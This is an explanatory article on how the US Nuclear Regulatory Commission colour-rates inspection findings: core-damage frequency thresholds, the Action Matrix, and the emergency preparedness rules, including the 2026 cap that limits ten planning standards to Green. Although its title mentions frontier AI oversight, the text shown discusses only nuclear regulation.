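# How the NRC Rates Safety Findings Without a Core-Damage Number, and What Frontier AI Oversight Could Learn

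## How the NRC colours findings, and why some have no core-damage number

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects commercial nuclear power plants in the US. It stations resident inspectors at every operating plant and sends in specialists from its regional offices. Since April 2000 it has rated each fault they find Green, White, Yellow or Red, in rising order of seriousness. The colour helps determine how closely the agency then watches the plant. This system of inspection, rating and response is called the Reactor Oversight Process, and the part that assigns the colours is called the significance determination process.

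When a pump or valve fails, the NRC usually bases the finding's colour on an estimate of how much the fault raised the chance of an accident that damages the reactor core. Analysts calculate this with a computer model of the plant. No such number exists for a faulty warning siren, a worker who received too large a dose of radiation, or a gap in a security fence. The NRC rates these findings on the same four-colour scale, using written standards, flowcharts, dose thresholds and structured judgement.

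### From an observation to a finding

When an inspector finds that a safety pump will not start, the NRC rates the mistake that led to the failure, if there was one, rather than the failure itself. The mistake must be by the company that holds the operating licence (the licensee), and the NRC calls it a performance deficiency. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a performance deficiency exists when the licensee failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. The NRC's current manual chapter, *Significance Determination Process* (2026), uses such a pump as its example. The pump is the "degraded condition", and the deficiency is the failure to write an adequate maintenance procedure.

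A pump that fails by chance therefore gets no colour. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) counts such failures as part of the background risk of running a large, complex plant, and leaves them to other procedures, such as a review of whether the rules are adequate. It also gives the example of a plant with three pieces of equipment out of service at once, one because of a deficiency, one because of random failure and one for planned maintenance. Together these outages might put the plant in a very serious position, but the NRC rates only the deficiency and assumes that the other two pieces of equipment are in their normal state. The colour therefore measures how much risk the licensee's deficiency added, which can be much less than the total risk at the time.

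Next the inspector decides whether the deficiency is minor. If so, it gets no colour and does not count as a finding, though the licensee must still correct any breach of the rules. Anything more than minor is a finding, which the inspector first tries to rate using the NRC's screening questions. Most findings are rated Green at this step and go no further.

A finding that does not screen as Green goes up to managers. An Inspection Finding Review Board agrees on what the deficiency was and how long the analysis should take. A Significance and Enforcement Review Panel then decides on a preliminary colour. If that colour is White or worse, the licensee can respond at a public conference or in writing before the final decision, and can appeal afterwards. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the issue. It listens to the licensee but does not negotiate. It tells its staff that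 the assumptions behind a rating need a clear and reasonable basis, not "proof".

### Seven cornerstones and four colours

Every finding belongs to one of seven areas of performance, which the NRC calls cornerstones. Four concern reactor safety: preventing events that could start an accident (initiating events), keeping safety systems ready to respond (mitigating systems), keeping the fuel cladding, cooling system and containment intact (barrier integrity), and emergency preparedness. Two concern radiation exposure, one for workers and one for the public. The seventh is physical protection, or security.

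For findings that analysts can calculate, the boundaries between colours are rises in core-damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year. A second measure, large early release frequency, estimates how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape early in an accident, and its limits are ten times stricter. The NRC sets these values, with a description in words beside each:

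| Colour | Rise in core-damage frequency, per year | Rise in large early release frequency, per year | Meaning in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) or less | 10⁻⁷ or less | Objectives fully met, normal risk |
| White | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁷, up to 10⁻⁶ | Acceptable, with minimal loss of safety margin |
| Yellow | Above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Still acceptable, with significant loss of margin |
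| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁵ | Possibly an unacceptable loss of margin |

Even a Red finding does not mean the public was in undue danger, since enough safety margin may remain. In several cornerstones, only the wording in the last column applies.

### A worked rating

To calculate a rating, the analyst averages the plant's risk over a year in which the fault was present for part of the time. If *f* is the fraction of the year that the fault lasted, then:

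new annual frequency = (frequency with the fault × *f*) + (normal frequency × (1 − *f*))

rise = new annual frequency − normal frequency

(The 2021 edition prints *f* in both terms of the first line. That looks like a slip, since a weighted average needs the rest of the year in the second term.)

A hypothetical plant has a normal core-damage frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which rises to 7 × 10⁻⁵ while a backup pump is out of action. A bad maintenance procedure disables the pump for a tenth of a year, about 36 days. The frequency for that year is then 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ plus 0.9 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, and the rise of 6 × 10⁻⁶ makes the finding White. The rise would have been 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is Yellow, if the pump had been out for twice as long, and about 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is Green, if staff had repaired it in five days.

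The same mistake on the same pump can therefore receive any of three colours, depending in large part on how long the fault lasts, including repair time. Each of the two middle bands spans a factor of ten, which the NRC regards as enough room for reasonable disagreement over assumptions, but this holds only for results near the middle of a band. In the example, an analyst who estimated twice the core-damage frequency with the fault present would have reached Yellow.

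The method changes a little when the licensee's mistake sets off an event, such as an emergency shutdown. Since the event happened, the analyst sets its frequency to 1, works out the probability that core damage would have followed, and subtracts the baseline probability.

### From colour to response

The final colour goes into the Action Matrix, a table that converts a plant's record into a level of NRC response. Its other inputs are performance indicators, statistics that licensees report every quarter and that the NRC colours on the same scale. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out five main columns:

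| Column | What puts a plant there | Main NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All inputs Green, or White findings that the licensee identified itself | Baseline inspection only |
| 2 | Other White inputs | An extra inspection of the licensee's analysis of causes |
| 3 | One Yellow | A broader extra inspection, and a meeting with the regional administrator |
| 4 | More than one Yellow, or one Red | The most extensive extra inspection, a letter recording the licensee's commitments, and a meeting with the Commission |
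| 5 | Unacceptable performance | An order to shut down |

A finding counts until the licensee satisfies the inspectors who check on it. If managers want a response outside the range for the plant's column, the NRC's executive director for operations must approve the deviation and inform the Commission.

These entry rules are new. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) announced revised criteria for Columns 2, 3 and 4 on 14 May 2026. A plant with only White inputs now stays in Column 2, however many it has, while a single Yellow moves it to Column 3, so the line between White and Yellow matters a lot. The matrix also treats all cornerstones alike, so a Yellow for a failure in the emergency plan counts as much as a Yellow for a broken pump.

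### Where the calculation stops

Core-damage frequency covers the chain of events that ends in a damaged core. An emergency plan matters only once an accident has begun, when staff must recognise how serious it is, warn the authorities and advise people nearby to shelter or leave. If a plant had no working means of warning anyone, its core-damage frequency would be the same as before, so the rise would be zero and the formula would give Green. The release measure goes one step further along the chain, but it would not change either, because the same amount of radioactive material escapes whether or not the people downwind have left.

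The core-damage calculation also fails for security findings, but for a different reason. Risk models treat a pump failure as a chance event whose rate analysts can estimate from experience. A saboteur looks for an unlocked gate or waits for a night when the camera is off, so the chance of an attack there depends partly on the weakness itself. Analysts could still estimate how likely core damage would be once an attack had begun, but they have no stable rate of attacks to multiply that probability by.

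Radiation protection is the clearest example. A worker can receive a harmful dose during a refuelling outage, when the reactor is shut down and there has been no accident. Contaminated water can leave the site during normal operation. Both cause harm without affecting core-damage frequency.

Fire findings fall between these cases. Analysts can model how a fire might spread and disable safety equipment, and internal fires contribute significantly to core-damage frequency in today's reactors. But a full fire analysis is a lot of work for something like a missing extinguisher, so the NRC asks simpler questions before it calculates the risk.

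### The decision to use one scale

In 1999, the NRC chose a single scale for findings with a calculated risk and for all others, mainly in reaction to its earlier programme, the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance. King (2026) recalls in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that critics saw the earlier programme as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency.

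The replacement took shape in two staff papers to the Commission, both signed by William Travers, then the executive director for operations. In January 1999, *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (SECY-99-007; Travers, 1999) proposed the seven cornerstones and a rule that crossing a threshold should mean the same thing for safety, and call for a similar response, whether the threshold was for a performance indicator or an inspection finding. The practical reason, according to an early version of the NRC's appendix for reactors at power, was that the staff could compare and "add" the two kinds of evidence if both were on one scale.

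The scale had gaps from the start. The staff set no boundary between White and Yellow, or between Yellow and Red, for some performance indicators because they could not tie those indicators directly to risk data. Several commenters also pointed out that the January paper did not explain how the NRC would rate inspection findings.

In March, *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements (Follow-up to SECY-99-007)* (SECY-99-007A; Travers, 1999) gave a partial answer, a risk-based screening method for initiating events, mitigating systems and barrier integrity. The staff were still drafting separate flowcharts and decision logic for emergency preparedness, radiation safety and security, and fire and shutdown risk also needed further work. The Commission approved both papers in June (Vietti-Cook, *Staff Requirements*, 1999), though Commissioner Dicus disapproved the second in part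 (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 1999). After a six-month pilot programme at eight plant sites, the staff judged the process ready to start on 2 April 2000 if they could settle the outstanding issues (NRC, 2000).

A good argument for the single scale is that it lets the NRC decide once, in public, when it writes the thresholds, how a radiation overexposure compares with a broken pump. Otherwise it would have to decide case by case, under pressure from a particular licensee. But the comparison rests on policy judgement. No measurement showed that a White emergency-planning finding equals a rise of one in a million in core-damage frequency, and the later record is needed to judge whether the colours mean the same across areas.

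### What every method must do

Several of the NRC's methods produce no risk figure, so it needs another way to hold them to a standard. Its technical basis lists attributes that apply in every cornerstone.

Objectivity comes first. It is meant to make ratings repeatable, so that different people who apply the method to the same facts and assumptions reach the same colour. Scrutability means that a technically informed outsider can follow how the NRC reached a rating and check it. Timeliness means meeting the 255-day goal. The methods should also help inspectors learn what to look for. The NRC alone is responsible for the result. It uses the colours only for this process, so that nobody confuses them with its other scales, such as the severity levels it uses in enforcement.

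Some of these conflict. More analysis might make a rating more accurate, but it would also make it late. The NRC sensibly favours speed, because the fault is in the past, the licensee has usually corrected it, and the only remaining decision is how much extra inspection to do. It therefore tolerates more uncertainty in a rating than in a licensing decision, which can affect a plant's risk for the rest of its life. Openness is also limited, because the NRC has restricted public access to its plant-specific risk models since the attacks of September 2001. Outsiders cannot rerun many of the calculations, so in that respect a published flowchart is easier to check than a calculated number.

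The NRC expects its regional offices and outsiders to review a new or heavily revised method. It then expects a trial, preferably on real examples, and possibly a pilot. Once a flowchart is in force, departures from it should be extremely rare. The panel must justify each one in writing and must not let it become a precedent.

### Risk-informed, risk-based, qualitative, deterministic

The NRC describes its process as risk-informed, meaning that decision-makers weigh the numerical results of a risk assessment together with qualitative insights and other relevant information. A risk-based decision would follow from the numerical results alone.

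The NRC concedes that its approach "might be considered" risk-based under the formal definition, because the colour depends so heavily on the figure. Its defence is that inspectors, technical staff and managers understand and challenge the assumptions behind the figure before they accept it. By that reasoning, whether a decision is risk-based depends on how people use the figure, and a panel that simply read a colour off a computer model would be making a risk-based decision even if the manual called it something else.

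"Qualitative" and "deterministic" are easy to confuse because both describe ratings without a core-damage figure. A deterministic method uses a fixed rule, such as a flowchart or threshold, to determine the colour from the facts without calculating probabilities. The rule can be numerical, as when a worker's dose is compared with a threshold. A qualitative method uses descriptions in place of numbers and may leave a good deal to judgement. A flowchart based on whether the licensee lost the ability to alert the public is both qualitative and deterministic. Appendix M, which the NRC reserves for findings that its risk tools cannot easily estimate, is qualitative but not deterministic, because managers weigh a list of factors and no rule fixes the answer.

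### The May 2026 change to minor issues

For most of the programme's life, the test for whether an issue was minor was in a manual chapter on issue screening, separate from the significance process. Inspectors answered general questions about whether a deficiency was more than minor, and they answered them inconsistently. King reports that the NRC's regions differed in how many Green findings they documented, and that the gap was widest in 2013. Guidance and training in 2015 narrowed the gap, but the training was given only once, experienced inspectors left, and complaints about inconsistency continued to appear in surveys and evaluations up to 2023.

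On 18 May 2026, after the Commission had approved King's proposal in March, the NRC moved the test into the significance process. The same package, together with changes approved earlier, cuts direct inspection hours by 38 percent. The appendices now contain more specific questions. Morgan Lewis give an example for safety systems that respond to accidents. If the system could still do its job without help, the deficiency is minor. If it could do so only after repairs, a revised procedure, a new analysis or a temporary substitute measure, the finding is Green. Staff who want to depart from a screening result must take the case to a review board and get approval from a director at headquarters.

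The NRC states that the change affects only the line between minor and Green, not how it evaluates possible White, Yellow and Red findings. The change could still have a small effect on how the NRC spots wider weaknesses, which it does by counting findings of all colours. Twenty findings in a year that involve human performance, or 12 that involve identifying and fixing problems, amount to a "theme" that the NRC raises with the licensee. If the new questions lead inspectors to rate more deficiencies as minor, fewer will be counted. At least one NRC staff member objected to the new screening in a formal non-concurrence.

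### Which appendix uses which logic

Each method has its own lettered appendix to the manual chapter. The table lists the main kind of logic each appendix uses and when it was revised. The revision dates come from the manual's July 2026 contents list (NRC 2026).

| Appendix | Subject | Main logic | Last revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reactor at power | Screening questions, then calculation | 30 April 2026 |
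| B | Emergency preparedness | Deterministic: flowcharts and written criteria | 14 May 2026 |
| C | Worker radiation safety | Deterministic: flowchart and dose thresholds | 19 August 2008 |
| D | Public radiation safety | Deterministic: flowcharts and dose thresholds | 24 September 2021 |
| E, Part I | Baseline security | Structured rating without a core-damage figure | 9 July 2026 |
| E, Part II | Mock-attack exercises | Not public | 24 September 2025 |
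| E, Part III | Fitness for duty during construction | Deterministic | 26 July 2018 |
| E, Part IV | Cybersecurity | Not public | 8 May 2026 |
| F | Fire protection | Qualitative screening, then calculation | 30 April 2026 |
| G | Reactor shut down | Screening questions, then calculation | 8 January 2020 (screening part 30 April 2026) |
| H | Containment | Calculation, using release frequency | 30 April 2026 |
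| I | Operator requalification | Deterministic | 30 April 2026 |
| J | Steam generator tubes | Tube-condition criteria, then calculation | 30 April 2026 |
| K | Maintenance risk | Screening questions, then calculation | 30 April 2026 |
| L | Plans for extensive damage | Deterministic | 30 April 2026 |
| M | Findings that other tools cannot rate | Qualitative judgement against listed factors | 30 April 2026 |

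## Emergency preparedness findings: is a required function lost or degraded?

Most faults in reactor emergency plans are found when nothing has gone wrong at the plant. An inspector might find sirens that nobody maintained, or a wrong number in the table that operators use to judge how serious an accident is. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) contains the rules for rating such faults. It is Appendix B to the manual chapter, and the current version took effect on 18 May 2026.

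The inspector works out which function of the plan the fault affects, then whether staff could still have performed that function in an emergency. The function is lost if they could not have performed it, and degraded if they could have done so only late or less well. The NRC has separate rules for mistakes during real emergencies and for weaknesses that a licensee misses in its own drills.

### Assuming that the emergency has happened

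When the NRC rates a fault in an emergency plan, it assumes that the emergency has already happened. It sets the probability at 1.0, so the chance of an accident at that plant does not affect the finding's colour. One reason is that the NRC requires emergency plans out of prudence, as the last layer of defence in depth, and not because calculated accident probabilities showed a need for them. Another is that plans must cover a wide range of accidents, and the less likely ones may do more harm, so no single accident's probability would be the right one to use.

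The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) rates a fault by the effect it would probably have had if an emergency had occurred, or would have if one occurred before the licensee fixed it. The state of the plant on the day of discovery does not affect the rating. For example, if the threshold for declaring an emergency at full power is wrong, the finding gets the same colour even if the reactor was shut down when the inspector noticed the error.

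This assumption lets the NRC rate faults that do not change the core-damage frequency, but it also makes the colours hard to compare with those for equipment. At a plant with a core-damage frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, the chance of core damage in a week is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A wrong alarm threshold that lasted only a week could still be Yellow, the same colour the rating examples give to one that lasted for years. For a broken pump, duration alone can move the finding across three colours. The NRC acknowledges that "risk" in emergency preparedness means the harm a release could do to the public, not the chance of an accident at the plant.

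### From planning standard to program element

Federal regulations set 16 planning standards for reactor emergency plans. The standards are worded broadly because they also apply to state and local plans, and they describe what a plan must contain rather than what staff must do. To rate findings, the NRC therefore restates each standard as one or more functions, which are things staff must be able to do or resources they must have. Each function depends on program elements, which are the plant's own procedures, people and equipment.

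The notification standard, for example, requires procedures for notifying state and local authorities and a way to warn the public. One of its functions is the ability to alert those authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. The program elements might include a dedicated telephone line, a message form, a procedure for sending it and a trained person on every shift.

One element can fail without the function being lost. If the dedicated line is dead but staff can still reach every authority in time by another route, the function survives. An inadequate plan or an unmet commitment can cause either a lost function or a degraded one, so the cause of a fault does not determine which it is. The NRC mainly judges how much any delay would impair the licensee's ability to produce an accurate and timely protective action recommendation, which is the licensee's advice to the authorities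 on sheltering or evacuation.

### The standards that can rise above Green

Four of the standards cover classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities and the public, estimating the radiation dose people might receive, and recommending protective actions. A failure at any of these steps could leave people in the path of a release with no warning or the wrong advice, so the NRC calls these standards risk-significant. It also treats two more standards, for staffing and emergency facilities, as risk-significant because the other work depends on them.

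| Planning standard in 10 CFR 50.47(b) | Function lost | Function degraded |
|---|---|---|
| (4) Classification | Yellow | White |
| (5) Notification | Yellow | White |
| (9) Dose assessment | Yellow | White |
| (10) Protective actions for the public | Yellow | White |
| (2) Staffing | No example of its own | White |
| (8) Facilities and equipment | White | Green |
| The other ten, in general | Green | Minor |

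None of the NRC's examples of a fault in the plan is Red. If a staffing or facilities fault leaves the plant unable to carry out one of the four main functions, the NRC may rate the loss of that function Yellow. Standard 10 also covers protective actions for workers on the site, but the NRC does not count these as risk-significant, and the examples for them go no higher than Green.

When the NRC first developed the method, emergency-planning specialists from the agency and the industry used their judgement, with input from members of the public, to pick out the most risk-significant standards. The NRC ranks the others lower because they do not directly affect what the licensee advises or how quickly that advice reaches the authorities.

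### Credit for backups

Two kinds of backup can lower a rating. A mitigating factor, such as a second instrument or a backup method described in the plan, was already in place when the fault was, or should have been, discovered. A compensatory measure is a temporary substitute that the licensee puts in place afterwards. Neither corrects the breach, and both generally affect only the finding's colour.

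The NRC gives credit for a compensatory measure only if it could do the job in a reasonably comparable way, though it need not perform as well as the original. A company microwave link could stand in for a failed telephone bridge, for instance, if staff could still notify every authority without significant delay. The inspector also checks that:

- written instructions cover the measure and the emergency staff know about it
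- the people who would use it have had training, unless it needs only their ordinary skills
- the equipment and people are readily available
- the licensee is giving the permanent repair an appropriate priority

Many of the examples set a time limit, such as 24 hours or seven days, for putting a substitute in place. The period starts at the time of discovery, which the NRC defines as the point when the licensee "knew or should have known" of the fault. If the licensee missed earlier chances to notice the fault, the period starts at the first one. A missed chance could be a routine test, a log review, an audit or an NRC notice about the same problem elsewhere. The inspector considers how easy the fault was to find, and how specific and relevant any warning was.

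This rule can change the colour. Suppose a ventilation failure makes a plant's technical support centre unusable, so engineers cannot do one of their main emergency jobs. A log review on 3 March shows the fault, but nobody acts. On the afternoon of 10 March, an engineer notices it and has a substitute room ready by the next morning. If the time is counted from 10 March, the licensee acted within 24 hours and the case does not meet even the Green example. If it is counted from 3 March, the centre went more than seven days without a substitute, which is White.

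The rule gives licensees a reason to look for faults, because time can count against them even when they don't know about a fault. It also allows hindsight bias, because an inspector who knows about the fault may find the old log entry more obvious than it was at the time. The NRC is more lenient after a hurricane, fire or loss of power, and during planned outages. In some of the examples, it then accepts a substitute for as long as the licensee gives repairs a high priority.

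### A wrong alarm threshold, branch by branch

US nuclear plants declare emergencies in four classes, from least to most serious: Notification of Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. Each class has a list of conditions that trigger it, such as a release of radioactive gas above a certain level. For each condition, the plant's emergency plan has one or more emergency action levels, which are the readings or observations that staff use to recognise the condition.

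Suppose that an arithmetic error sets the action level on a vent-stack radiation monitor ten times too high. A release that called for a General Emergency might not reach the threshold, so operators relying on the monitor would not declare one. The colour depends on what else in the approved scheme would have led them to do so:

- If there was nothing else, the classification function is lost and the finding is Yellow.
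- If they would have declared the emergency correctly, but only after waiting for a laboratory to analyse a gas sample and so missing the 15-minute limit for a declaration, the function is degraded and the finding is White.
- If another action level would have led to a correct declaration within the 15 minutes, the function is intact and the finding is Green.

For less serious emergencies the colours are lower:

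| Emergency that staff would have missed | No alternative | Late alternative | Timely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Emergency | Yellow | White | Green |
| Site Area Emergency | White | Green | No example |
| Alert or Unusual Event | Green | Green | No example |

The NRC explains that a wrong threshold for declaring one class of emergency matters only in an emergency of that class, whereas a fault in notification could affect emergencies of every class. The class therefore serves as a measure of how bad the consequences would be. A rating that also reflected likelihood would give less weight to the threshold for a General Emergency, the rarest class.

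Whether an alternative is timely can depend on the physics of the accident. The NRC gives the example of two signs of fuel damage, low water level in the reactor vessel and high radiation in the drywell (the part of the containment around the vessel). Water level falls before the core is damaged, so operators can still act on it in time if the radiation threshold is wrong. But if the water-level threshold is wrong, they would probably have to wait for the radiation to rise, which happens only after the damage. For a General Emergency, a wrong radiation threshold could therefore be rated Green and a wrong water-level threshold White.

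Extra instruments do not always help, because the NRC counts a list of redundant channels as one action level. Three monitors that share the same wrong threshold therefore provide no alternative. The NRC also gives no credit for certain signs that a barrier might soon fail, because the classification scheme does not always have an alternative for them.

A threshold can also be too low, so that staff declare too serious an emergency. The finding is White if the declaration would lead the licensee to recommend unnecessary protective action, or local authorities to take it automatically under their own procedures. The finding is Green if the only result would be an unnecessary declaration. The NRC takes this error seriously because protective actions can endanger people's health, and here they would avoid no radiation dose.

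The NRC may consider a lighter response, called enforcement discretion, when a licensee itself finds a design or engineering mistake that has no reasonable link to its present performance. The mistake is normally more than three years old, and the NRC gives miscalculated thresholds as one example.

### Distance, duration and sirens

For warnings and evacuation advice, the colour depends largely on distance from the plant. If both the main and backup means of alerting people fail, the finding is Yellow within 5 miles and White between 5 and 10 miles. If the main system fails for everyone within 5 miles but the backup works, the finding is White. If only the backup fails, it is Green. For protective action recommendations, the finding is Yellow if the process would not produce the necessary advice for areas within 5 miles, White for areas between 5 and 10 miles, and Green for areas beyond the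 emergency planning zone.

When poor testing or maintenance puts sirens and other parts of the public warning system out of action, the NRC looks at how much of the system is out and for how long. Multiplying the two gives the equivalent number of days with the whole system out:

| Length of outage | Share out for Yellow | Whole-system days | Share out for White | Whole-system days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
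| Over 35 days (Yellow) or 25 days (White) | 100% | 35 | 100% | 25 |
| Over 45 days | Over 80% | 36 | Over 48% | 22 |
| Over 90 days | Over 40% | 36 | Over 24% | 22 |
| Over 6 months | Over 20% | About 36 | Over 12% | About 22 |

The limits therefore come to about 36 whole-system days for Yellow and 22 for White, except in the top row, where the White limit is a slightly more lenient 25. In effect, losing a fifth of the system for six months counts the same as losing all of it for five weeks.

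This does not fit well with the assumption that the emergency has happened. On the day of an accident, a system with a fifth of its sirens out would still warn most people, and one with all of them out would warn nobody. Adding up the days makes sense only if the likelihood of an accident during the outage matters, and the NRC set that likelihood aside. The mixture is probably reasonable in practice, since otherwise a brief failure of the whole system would be rated as severely as a long one. But duration then affects the rating for sirens and not for alarm thresholds.

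The NRC says it uses time limits and percentages to make ratings more objective and consistent. For public warning systems, it also relies on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which approves the systems' design. FEMA must review a substitute for failed sirens before the NRC gives the licensee credit for it.

### The decision to cap ten standards at Green

Before the May 2026 revision, a finding under any of the other ten standards could also be rated above Green. The staff had been trying to change the emergency preparedness method for several years. In June 2019 they sent the Commission SECY-19-0067, a set of proposals for the whole oversight process, which the NRC published with a separate enclosure on emergency preparedness. That August, the NRC (2019) requested public comment and singled out emergency preparedness in a list of possible longer-term changes. The staff also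 discussed the subject with industry executives in November, according to Govan's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Monthly Public Meeting*. In August 2021, Vietti-Cook recorded that the Commission had approved the staff's request to withdraw the 2019 paper because they had new information that they had not considered when writing it.

The staff then submitted a narrower paper, SECY-22-0089, dated 22 September 2022 in the NRC's *Commission Papers (SECY) for 2022*. They recommended Option 2, which would allow ratings above Green only for findings under the four risk-significant standards or the standards for staffing and facilities, partly so that inspectors could concentrate on the standards that matter most for public health and safety. The NRC now also says it doesn't need to separate White from Green for the other ten standards, because their functions have no direct impact on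 public risk.

All five commissioners approved the proposal and filed comments. According to the NRC's voting record, Chair Christopher Hanson and Commissioner Jeff Baran voted in December 2022. Commissioners Bradley Crowell, David Wright and Annie Caputo voted in February 2023. Brooke Clark, the Commission's secretary, issued the decision on 9 February.

Explaining his vote in *Response Sheet*, Crowell (2023) noted the staff's concern that people might think the ten standards had become less important. He encouraged the staff to stress to all licensees that they must still meet every standard "without exception". The 2026 documents do this. In its technical basis, the NRC calls the other standards "just as important" for judging whether there is reasonable assurance that the plan would protect the public.

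More than three years passed between the decision and the revised appendix. By then the NRC was also responding to the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear regulation, and to a 2025 executive order on reforming the agency.

### The case against the cap

A Green cap could hide a serious fault. The NRC partly addresses this by basing the rating on a risk-significant function when a fault under one of the ten standards also causes a significant problem with that function. Suppose a plant has no working channel between its emergency staff and the outside authorities for more than 24 hours, and provides no substitute. That is Green under the communications standard, but the plant also could not notify any authority within 15 minutes, which is Yellow under the notification standard.

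This works less well for harm that does not come from late warnings or wrong advice. The finding is Green if no qualified hospital or ambulance service has agreed to treat people who are both injured and contaminated, or if workers lack the radiation protection they would need for emergency work essential to public safety. It is also Green if emergency information is so late or inaccurate that "the health and safety of the public would be compromised". These examples are hard to reconcile with the NRC's statement that the ten standards have no direct impact on public risk. Crowell described the standards as "documentation-related", which fits the one on maintaining the plan but not the one on medical care.

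The cap also affects smaller faults. When a function under one of the ten standards is only degraded, for example by an equipment shortage that would impair emergency work without preventing it, the deficiency is usually minor. Minor deficiencies do not count when the NRC looks for patterns across a plant's findings, so it may miss an early sign of wider decline.

A speaker quoted by Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) made a related argument about White findings in general, citing the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. Pilgrim entered Column 4 of the Action Matrix in September 2015 after three White findings and no Yellow or Red ones, and the closer inspection that followed uncovered major problems. The case shows that several moderate findings can lead inspectors to something worse, and there are now fewer such findings under the ten standards. It does not show that this cap is a mistake, because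 the speaker was arguing against other changes to the oversight process and did not say that the three findings concerned emergency planning.

The distinction has also begun to influence proposals for other rules. A licensee that wants to change its emergency plan must first review whether the change would make the plan less effective. According to the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has recommended requiring this "reduction in effectiveness" review only for changes that affect risk-significant standards, citing the revised rating method as the model. The cap lowers the rating for a fault but leaves the requirement in place. The proposal would go further, because a licensee could weaken its arrangements under the other standards without first assessing the effect on the plan.

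The cap seems justified where a fault matters only because it might delay a warning, since the NRC can still rate the delay itself. The argument for the cap is much weaker when the fault is in medical care or the protection of emergency workers.

### Loose ends in the text

The revised appendix contains several inconsistencies, and some of them could change a finding's colour. The NRC defines staffing and facilities as risk-significant for this procedure, but a later section of the same document calls them "NON-RSPS", its abbreviation for standards that are not risk-significant. The technical basis has the same contradiction about staffing. The examples suggest that they fall between the two categories. If an emergency facility is out of use for three days with no substitute, the inspector has to check two rules. The facilities table gives Green, but a separate rule allows White if the outage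 degrades one of the four main functions.

The alarm example has a more serious problem. According to the text, inspectors generally may not give credit for an alternative that belongs to a different initiating condition, meaning a different kind of event on the list for that emergency class. Yet the table beside it allows credit for "other EALs or ICs", meaning other action levels or initiating conditions. If the only alternative was late and belonged to a different condition, the finding would be Yellow under the text but White under the table. The NRC's technical basis mentions only other action levels, which supports the stricter reading.

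For dose assessment, the Yellow and White examples overlap. Both cover the loss of all equipment, including backups, for more than 24 hours. Yellow applies if the licensee has no means of making an immediate assessment, and White applies if it has put no compensatory measure in place. A plant that has lost all its equipment and has no substitute would seem to meet both descriptions.

Other entries appear to conflict with the cap. The table for maintaining the emergency plan still has a White heading for a lost function, with "None" written beneath it, although nothing under that standard can now exceed Green. The drill standard is one of the ten, but some failures under it can still be White when they involve a risk-significant function. One Green example is a fault that would make the site lose its risk-significant functions during an attack, although losing such a function is Yellow elsewhere.

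The largest inconsistency is that findings that would lead to the same unnecessary evacuation can receive different colours, depending on which part of the emergency plan was wrong. If the process for making recommendations would advise people to leave an area that did not need evacuating, the finding is Green. If the same advice resulted from declaring too serious an emergency, the finding is White. If it resulted from a faulty dose projection, the finding could be White or Yellow. The NRC added the Green example in September 2015 to deal with issues from an enforcement case, EA 15-072.

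The NRC requires inspectors to discuss every possible rating above Green with a specialist branch at headquarters. Where the text supports two colours, the branch can settle the conflict case by case. This should help keep ratings consistent between regions, but an outsider could not work out those ratings from the published rules alone.

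## Real emergencies, drills and faults the plant finds itself

A sound emergency plan can still fail if the people carrying it out make mistakes. A shift manager might misread a correct alarm threshold or forget to call the county. The NRC rates such a mistake if it happens in a real emergency, but if it happens in a drill, the NRC usually judges instead whether the licensee noticed the mistake and corrected its cause.

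### Colours for a real emergency

The colour the NRC gives a failure in a real emergency depends on the emergency class and on whether the failed function falls under a risk-significant standard. The NRC publishes its current chart only as an image, so the colours below come from the text of the 2015 edition. The NRC was already using the same colours in 2003.

| Emergency class | Failure under a risk-significant standard | Failure under another standard |
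|---|---|---|
| General Emergency | Red | Yellow |
| Site Area Emergency | Yellow | White |
| Alert | White | Green |
| Notification of Unusual Event | Green | Green |

In the 2015 edition, only a failure during a General Emergency can lead to a Red finding in emergency preparedness. The Green cap on ten of the standards does not apply after a real event, because the NRC still considers every standard for a higher rating. Staffing and facilities were in the right-hand column in 2015, but the NRC now defines them as risk-significant, so a staffing failure in a General Emergency may now be rated Red instead of Yellow.

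Suppose conditions call for a Site Area Emergency but the licensee declares only an Alert. The NRC rates the error by the class the licensee should have declared, so the finding is Yellow. If it used the declared class, the finding would be White and the licensee would benefit from its own mistake. Declaring too low a class can also cause other failures, such as not calling in extra staff. The inspector records these but rates only the classification error. A failure with a separate cause can be a second finding, for example if the licensee discovers the missed declaration and doesn't tell the NRC within an hour.

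The NRC reasons that failures in real emergencies generally deserve higher ratings than faults in plans, because the public may have been at risk. The ratings in its chart only partly follow this principle. If a plant has lost its ability to notify the authorities, the finding is Yellow. If staff fail to notify them in a real emergency, the finding ranges from Red in a General Emergency to Green in an Unusual Event. The lost ability can rate higher than a real failure because it could affect the response to any emergency, not just the one that happened.

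When a fault in the plan caused the failure in a real emergency, the inspector rates the finding by both methods and uses the higher colour. A failed notification during an Alert is therefore White if the crew ignored a good procedure, but Yellow if they followed one that could never have worked. This seems right, since the bad procedure would fail again in a worse emergency.

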